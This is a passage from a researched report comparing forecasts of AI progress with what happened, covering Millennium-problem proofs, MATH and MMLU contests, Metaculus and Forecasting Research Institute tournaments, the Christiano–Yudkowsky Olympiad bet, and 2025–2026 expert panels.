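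One such miss does not prove bad judgement, but Todd cites reports that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems, which luck on a single problem would not explain.

### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

The second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved ten weeks after the first. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that primes thin out irregularly as numbers grow, and that Riemann linked this pattern to the behaviour of what is now called the Riemann zeta function. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he found while working with Claude.

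Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a conventional paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result, and several separately written programs then checked the underlying proof. Two of those programs come with a proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

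How far this counts as a second success for AI depends on how much Alpöge contributed. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, argues that AI could not have done it alone, because an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. If the milestone requires a machine to work with little help, the Riemann proof may not meet it. This doesn't affect the forecasts, because the Navier–Stokes proof had already resolved them. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes than OpenAI's, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

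Forecasters seem to have been slow to adjust even after September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that one week before Alpöge announced the proof, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky doesn't name the forecasters, so this is weaker evidence than the surveys. The forecast also concerns a single problem, which could reasonably have a later date than the first success on any of the six. But a date nine years away took little account of what AI had just done on Navier–Stokes.

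## Crowd forecasts of the MATH and MMLU benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from people who compete for money based on their accuracy. The researchers who answered the surveys, by contrast, earned nothing for being right, and nobody scored their answers until years later. Steinhardt asked the forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He had helped create two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. The first forecasts for both were much too low, and a year later only some forecasters had corrected the error.

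### What MATH and MMLU test

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions. In one problem, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the system must find how many different groups of two he can choose. He can take two yellow marbles (one way) or two marbles of different colours (six ways), so the answer is 7. The system has to produce the answer itself, and a program checks whether it matches the correct one, so guessing rarely helps.

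Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) tested several models on MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, and the best got 6.9% of the problems right. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and one who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones. If that trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, to reach 40%. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, had about 10¹¹. They concluded that progress on MATH would probably require new methods.

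MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge of 57 subjects with 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions, many from practice exams. One high-school question asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, with the options 75, 76, 22 and 23 (the answer is 76). A much harder one describes a patient's blood results after a thyroid operation and asks which damaged vessel explains them. Guessing scores 25%. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) reported that online workers without special training scored 34.5% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. They estimated that experts would score about 90% in their own subjects.

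### The Hypermind contest of 2021

Steinhardt held the contest on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate forecasts, and it stayed open until the end of September 2021. The other two benchmarks were about vision. One tests whether a program can recognise what is happening in a video, and the other, adversarial CIFAR-10, whether it can still recognise small pictures after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

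Participants gave a probability distribution for each benchmark and year, so the contest recorded both their best guess and how unlikely they thought other scores were. The pay was low. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, with more of it assigned to the later years. The 2022 prizes totaled $3,000 across six questions, two of which were about computing power. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, so the prizes averaged about $8 per person for each 2022 question.

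| Benchmark | Crowd forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| Image recognition under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. The two vision results fell inside theirs, though towards the edges.

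The crowd slightly overestimated progress on image recognition under attack, though this error was larger than its underestimate of progress on video. The participants' serious errors were both about language models, so they did not underestimate everything in AI. Steinhardt found the contrast worrying because resistance to attack matters for safety, and it was the only thing that had progressed more slowly than expected.

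DeepMind's Gopher model scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021, about ten weeks after the contest closed, already beating the crowd's forecast for June 2022. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reported that DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had reached 67.6%, higher than the 63.4% the crowd had forecast for June 2023.

### The error on MATH in years

The 50.3% on MATH came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical and scientific text. It had 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3 but far fewer than the 10³⁵ that Hendrycks and colleagues had estimated. This does not refute their estimate, which assumed that only model size would change. Minerva also used newer methods, such as writing out its reasoning and choosing the most common of many answers.

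Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted, apparently by coincidence. If it had published a day later, the official score for 2022 would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. Measuring the error in years is also useful, because the error in percentage points on a fixed date can depend heavily on when a result happens to be published.

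The crowd expected scores on MATH of about 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The best score on record never falls, so a median forecast of 52% for June 2025 implies a median date of June 2025 for reaching 52%. A straight line between the last two forecasts reaches 50.3% at about the end of May 2025, nearly three years after a model achieved that score. Counting from the middle of August 2021, the crowd expected a wait of about 45 months, and the actual wait was between 10 and 11. The ratio of the actual wait to the expected wait is about 0.23, slightly worse than the 2016 survey's 0.27 for the Putnam, and it would be almost the same if the result had come a day later.

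### Whether better forecasters would have done better

Two features of the Hypermind forecasts might explain the error, though forecasters affected by neither made much the same mistake. Participants had little reason to do much research for $8, and Hypermind limited how wide a distribution they could enter, which made some of them look more certain than they were.

Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group he chose for its good record and its interest in AI. Its members could enter any probability distribution. They gave about a one in four chance that the best MATH score by 2026 would be higher than 50.3%, a score AI had already reached in 2022.

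Eli Lifland, a member of Samotsvety who ranked first on another forecasting site, entered the Hypermind contest and expected slower progress on MATH and MMLU than the crowd did. He later thought that the MMLU result might have fallen within his 90% range if he had been freer to choose his distribution, but that the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile. He says in *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* (Lifland, 2022) that he underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He still finished 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round, so most entrants probably did no better.

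In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised that the crowd expected a score above 50% on MATH as early as 2025. He believed a typical machine learning researcher would have given an even lower forecast than his. That may be true, but he had no recorded forecasts to support it, only conversations and the memory of someone telling his group that MATH was too hard to be useful.

### The second year

In July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group, Steinhardt (2022) published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He started by extending the trend in MATH scores, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month since the benchmark came out, and got 85% a year later. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a large first jump, so he assumed 60% of that speed and got 71%. He reached a similar figure by listing possible improvements and guessing how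 much each would add. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus crowd's forecast was 74%.

| | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind's median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus' median, July 2022 | 74% | About 82% |
| Steinhardt's median, July 2022 | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Both results came from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Steinhardt (2023) reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that the MATH score was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution and the MMLU score at the 66th. He had slightly overestimated the MATH score and slightly underestimated the MMLU score, and neither result should have surprised him. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better than he had.

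Hypermind did worst. Its forecast for MATH was reasonable, and Steinhardt thought it better than his own because it was more precise and still included the result. But the MMLU result was again far outside its range. The participants had until the middle of August to forecast, a month longer than Steinhardt gave himself, and he had already said publicly that their MMLU median looked too low. He pointed out that a model combining the strengths of Chinchilla and Minerva would score about 74%, more than the participants expected after another year of research. Steinhardt ranked the experts and superforecasters from a separate 2022 tournament below Metaculus and above Hypermind.

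These are only two results, and Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of unclear cases on MATH, which he admitted was "a bit sketchy". Whether the MATH forecasts were too high or too low also depended on the rules. The OpenAI team behind the 69.6% had a better method for choosing among the model's answers that added about ten points, but the method used training data that the rules did not allow. With those points, the score would have been close to 80%, and Steinhardt and Metaculus would both have been too pessimistic. Soon after the deadline, another team reported 84.3% for GPT-4 when it could run its own code. Commenters on Steinhardt's article disagreed about whether that should count, since the human contestants had no calculators.

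Even so, forecasts rose sharply within a year. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd expected 52% on MATH by June 2025, and in July 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected 88%. These were different groups, but Minerva's result had clearly raised forecasters' expectations.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

Steinhardt's contest covered only four benchmarks. In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus that produced a larger set of forecasts. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) lists the tournament's dates as December 2020 to May 2023 and its prizes as $50,000, including $6,500 for essays in a category named after Hubert Dreyfus. Forecasters predicted outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead.

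Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 questions, out of 111, that had a clear outcome by June 2023. For each question, Prieto checked where the outcome fell in the crowd's final distribution. If a crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes should fall in each tenth of its distributions. The results across all 69 questions were consistent with this and showed no sign of bias overall.

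The picture changed when Prieto separated the questions by subject:

| Subject | Example | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Too pessimistic |
| Computing power | Total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers | Too optimistic |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too optimistic |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too optimistic, possibly by chance |

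The difference between benchmarks and the other three subjects is probably not due to chance. In a regression, each subject differed from benchmarks with a p-value below 0.01, although a second test found a small overlap between benchmarks and economic indicators. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of its forecast distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median.

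Prieto considers whether AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but doubts that some of the other questions measure AI progress at all. The fastest supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and several lacked the graphics processors that AI training relies on. The number of papers published in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Lifland, who came 15th in the tournament, mistakenly extended a trend in paper counts without allowing for the time of year. Most of the forecasts also covered dates before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

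These objections weaken the evidence that forecasters overestimated AI's wider effects. They weaken the benchmark finding much less. That finding agrees with the MATH and MMLU results, which came from a different group of forecasters, although the same new language models could have beaten the forecasts in both contests.

The crowd's accuracy was also poor. Prieto used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and a forecaster who treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Part of that difference is because many tournament questions closed more than a year before the outcome was known, which is unusual on the site.

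### Metaculus' record on AI and on everything else

Metaculus publishes two combined forecasts for yes-or-no questions. The community prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus prediction also gives more weight to users with good records, and moves the result further from 50%. *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) found that the community prediction had a Brier score of 0.237 in the site's artificial intelligence category, barely better than always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that this category left out many of its AI questions, and calculated a score of 0.207 for a fuller set of 64 questions.

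| | All questions | AI category only | Fuller set of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.126 | 0.237 | 0.207 |
| Metaculus prediction | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.182 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Metaculus did worse on AI than on its questions as a whole by all of these figures, but its users did not necessarily understand AI less well. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores badly on questions whose answers are truly uncertain. When Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd that gave the same probabilities on the 64 questions, the simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The argument is sound, though the company has an interest in defending its record. On 88 AI questions that asked for a number or a date, the Metaculus crowd also did much better than a forecast that spread its probability evenly, with an average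 error score of 0.096 against 0.172.

Brier scores do not show the direction of the errors, but an earlier study, *An examination of Metaculus’ resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), did examine it. On 41 questions about whether some development in AI would happen by a certain date, the crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated crowd would see so few only 2.5% of the time. They were probably not independent, and Dillon called the result weak evidence that the crowd expected too much progress. On 16 questions about quantities, eight outcomes suggested faster progress than forecast and eight suggested slower progress.

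The yes-or-no questions mostly covered short periods, with a median of 77 days, so they provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Some of the expected developments also failed to happen for reasons largely unrelated to AI capabilities. On one question, researchers met the technical requirements but did not submit the work to a journal, which the question also required.

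## The 2022 tournament of superforecasters and experts, and the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, who are good at predicting in general, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. This allowed a comparison of the two groups that the Hypermind and Metaculus contests didn't, because anyone could enter those. Both groups made their worst error about AI on the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025, about ten years before the superforecasters' median date and five years before the experts'.

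### How the tournament worked

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the two numbers, probably by mistake.) The experts mostly worked in universities, research labs and think tanks, and they specialised in different dangers, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute uses "domain experts" to mean people answering questions about their own subject.

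According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, only nine AI specialists gave a date for the arrival of advanced AI, compared with more than thirty superforecasters. If a similar number of specialists answered the other AI questions, one or two of them could have noticeably shifted the experts' figures.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament's forecasts as the best available estimates of the risk of biological catastrophe and describes how the rounds worked. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the members argued over the questions again before submitting new forecasts. There were 59 questions, many of which covered several dates, or 172 if each date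 is counted as a separate question. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, participants gave five percentiles of their probability distribution, from the 5th to the 95th.

Rewarding accuracy is simple when the answer will be known in two years, but many of the questions were about 2050 or 2100. For these, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. It also rewarded participants for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

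Although participants wrote more than five million words, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views on the largest questions in four months of discussion. Avital Morris, who co-wrote the institute's look back at the tournament, says the organisers had expected the groups to converge. At the end, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

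Discussion did help the superforecasters catch up on recent facts. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that any system would score above 55% on MATH by 2024, apparently because many of them had not heard that Minerva had scored 50.3%. They raised their forecasts considerably in later rounds. One participant cited the Hypermind crowd's error as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

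### The forecasts about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute published its study of the tournament's accuracy in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on a test or contest: MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad and QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. The table shows the institute's figures for the probability each group gave to the actual outcome of each question.

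| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the three benchmarks, these are presumably the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, since any exact score is unlikely. The experts gave all four results a higher chance, but still less than 50% each.

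Some of the progress had already happened in private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament closed, and announced it the following March. At least one participant knew its MMLU score and so stayed out of that question. The others were forecasting a result that already existed, like the Metaculus users who forecast a computer victory at Go after AlphaGo had secretly beaten Fan Hui. The same problem affected the question about the cost of the most expensive AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, but GPT-4 had probably cost around $60 million already.

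In the full accuracy report, the superforecasters' median year for the Olympiad question is 2035 and the domain experts' is 2030. Since the Olympiad takes place every July, these medians imply waits of about 12.7 and 7.7 years from the end of October 2022. The actual wait was 2.7 years, so the ratio of actual to forecast wait was 0.21 for the superforecasters and 0.35 for the experts. The researchers surveyed in 2016 had a ratio of 0.27 for the Putnam, so the superforecasters did slightly worse on a similar milestone despite forecasting six years later.

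### Why four AI questions are a small sample

Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster gives an average probability of 50% to results at least as high, or as early, as the actual ones. Both groups' averages are well below that. Chance could explain some of the difference, but how much depends on whether the four questions were independent.

If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster's average would be as low as the experts' 24.6% about one time in 25, and as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% about one time in a thousand. At the other extreme, if a single cause determined all four results, they would count as one question, and the chances would be about one in four for the experts' average and one in ten for the superforecasters'.

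The true figures are somewhere in between. A better general language model raises scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together, and both MATH and the Olympiad test competition mathematics. If the four questions count as about two independent ones, the chances are roughly one in eight for the experts and one in fifty for the superforecasters. These calculations are only a rough guide because they treat each group as one forecaster. They suggest that the superforecasters were biased on these questions, but this tournament alone is weak evidence that the experts were. Adding the Hypermind results strengthens that evidence, although the same language models produced many of those results too.

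The Olympiad question was also included in the study only because gold came early, which makes the forecasters look more pessimistic about progress. The tournament's other questions about dates, such as when an AI-written book would become a New York Times bestseller, were still open. The three benchmark questions had fixed dates, so they don't have this problem. Without the Olympiad question, the averages rise to 12.2% for the superforecasters and 30% for the experts, so both groups still underestimated progress.

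### Green technology and the simple rules

Although the experts were more accurate on AI, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

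By contrast, participants overestimated progress in green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to quickly become cheap and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to quickly spread.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

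In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters did not, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which in 2022 made forecasts about AI more accurate. The tournament results are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they do show that participants did not underestimate technological progress in general.

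The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either rule. Taking the median of all their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. A no-change rule would have predicted AI progress badly. It would have kept the forecast for MATH at Minerva's 50.3% and given no chance of a gold medal. A superforecaster who had learned from other subjects to predict little change would have had good reason to do so on most of the 38 questions, but would have done badly on the AI ones.

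The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose views about long-run risks to trust, but it found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of those risks. The choice of questions may be part of the reason, since Morris reports that people who disagreed strongly about extinction often gave similar short-run forecasts. The next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

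### The odds that Christiano and Yudkowsky gave

Months before the tournament, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued about the future of AI, gave odds on the Olympiad. Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term question on which these views led to different forecasts, and settled on whether an AI built before one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would be able to win gold at it. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano records that he gave this less than an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%.

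Christiano first said less than 4%, then raised his figure after looking at actual problems and the scores needed for a medal, as he explains in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. He kept 4% as his upper limit for an AI solving the hardest problem of an Olympiad. Both men based the conditions on the IMO Grand Challenge, a public contest to build a program that could win gold within the normal time limits. Yudkowsky objected to its rule that the program had to be open-source before the Olympiad began, because a company could have the ability and keep it secret.

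Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money. Christiano said that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit if AI won gold. The scoring rule takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two men gave to what happened. Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. If AI had not won gold, Christiano would have earned only about 0.13 bits, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Someone who had considered the two men equally reliable on such questions should make a modest change after the gold and favour Yudkowsky by two to one.

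Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, so both men were too pessimistic, though neither said it was nearly impossible. The tournament's domain experts gave it 8.6% in the autumn of 2022, about the same as Christiano. The superforecasters gave it 2.3%, less than a third of Christiano's limit, even though they, unlike him, had Minerva's results to consider. On the same scoring rule, Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by about 2.8 bits.

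Christiano also wrote in advance that if he lost, the gold would be fairly significant evidence that powerful AI was coming sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

### From silver in 2024 to perfect scores in 2026

The Olympiad is a contest for high-school students. They have two sessions of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. Every problem is worth seven points and, unlike the problems in MATH, requires a complete proof. The organisers set the medal thresholds each year after seeing the scores, so that about one contestant in twelve gets gold.

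In July 2024, two Google systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof solved the hardest problem, which only five contestants had managed. But people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them, so the result did not meet Christiano's conditions for either gold or the hardest problem.

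A year later OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, by Willison, quotes OpenAI as saying that its model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, in two sessions of the normal length and without tools or internet access. Google's model also worked in ordinary language within the time limit. Traders on Manifold raised the probability of a gold to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the question later resolved as yes with Christiano's agreement.

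Full marks on five problems gave each model 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. If the models had failed one more problem, they would have missed gold, and Yudkowsky would probably have lost the bet. Even if gold had come in July 2026, the tournament's forecasts would still have been too pessimistic, with ratios of 0.29 for the superforecasters and 0.48 for the experts.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little new ability. According to the article, the five problems the models solved were no harder than others AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved before. Christiano had expected to learn more from a gold medal, but he was comparing it with what AI could do in early 2022, while Epoch AI was comparing it with what AI could do a few weeks earlier. The result could therefore still be a large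 surprise to people who had made their forecasts in 2022.

Several AI systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July. A January forecast in Planned Obsolescence had put the chance that AI would solve the Olympiad's hardest problem at about 80%.

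## Short-range forecasts and published scenarios, checked against events

Many participants in the 2022 tournament had no special knowledge of AI, and they forecast benchmark scores about two years ahead. Since late 2024, people who follow AI closely have published many forecasts for the following year or two, and several have since graded them. Their benchmark forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate, with errors in both directions, but they did worse on company revenue. A panel with a broader mix of experts was still much too pessimistic in 2025 and 2026.

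### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI counted 421 respondents, most of them recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Of the respondents, 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 there would be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The estimate from the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 was 2047.

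| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real faults in Python software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

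On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code a system starts with, and 1 matches that of a human expert. The second figures for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath are the scores of o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

The forecasts were almost exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified. The largest error was on Cybench, where respondents expected the best system to fail 38% of the tasks and it failed 18%. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI thinks some of them ignored the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the attention these would attract.

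The OSWorld error is harder to interpret. Epoch AI first recorded a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the gap between forecast and result. The benchmark's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the results did not refer to quite the same test.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the actual result because two opposite errors offset each other. Before o3, when the best score was 2%, the median forecast was well below the eventual result. After o3 raised the best score to about 24%, the median of the new forecasts was somewhat too high. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, a third of the people on the final leaderboard had forecast before o3, so a different mix would have made the overall median less accurate.

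Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the result, and the average was about 81%. These respondents were therefore well calibrated on benchmarks in 2025, at least as a group.

Respondents were much less accurate about revenue. They forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate) of $16 billion, but the three companies reached $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges included that figure. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to that figure would have produced a forecast of about $22 billion, still more than a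 quarter too low.

Respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, up from about 0.4% a year earlier.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Respondents gave a 60% chance for hacking and 65% for acting autonomously, and OpenAI raised both ratings. They gave only 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised that rating too. Many had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, but the higher rating required only that a model give meaningful help to people with basic training.

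Biology experts made a similar mistake. In *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts thought models were years away from a score on a virology test that one model had already reached. Epoch AI says both the biology experts and the superforecasters in that study drastically underestimated how much models could help. Part of their error was misjudging what existing models could do, rather than how fast models would improve.

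### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest respondents chose to take part, and many shared the same outlook. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its panel to represent the experts policymakers would likely consult. It has surveyed them roughly every month since June 2025 and plans to continue through 2028. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people in policy and think tanks. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

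For most quantities, each panellist gives a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, much longer than quick guesses would take. About half of the total spread in the answers came from disagreement between panellists and half from each panellist's own uncertainty.

Some of the questions depend on the panel's later opinion. One asked what share of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then changed the wording after readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Questions with a published score or revenue figure are easier to check.

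The forecasts for FrontierMath were far too low. In 2025 the median expert expected a best score of 75% by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected at least 90%. Todd reports that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI therefore passed 75% in little more than a year, while the median expert had expected that to take more than five. The ratio of actual to forecast time was less than 0.25, which is about as bad as the Hypermind crowd's forecast for MATH in 2021.

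In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel to forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

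A reader of the institute's article objected that this looks more dramatic than it was, because the test had only 15 hard problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, adding two to what models could already solve. The objection is fair as a comment on how much the models had improved, but the panel was forecasting the best score by a single model, and its median for 2026 was equivalent to about two problems out of 15.

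*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, also includes forecasts of time horizons, a measure of AI ability at software work used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

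Anthropic had been using that model internally since February, so panellists were again forecasting a measurement of a model that already existed. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts would have been slightly too high if the horizon had then stopped growing for the rest of the year, but that was never likely. On the same panel, superforecasters expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037. Unusually, the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question.

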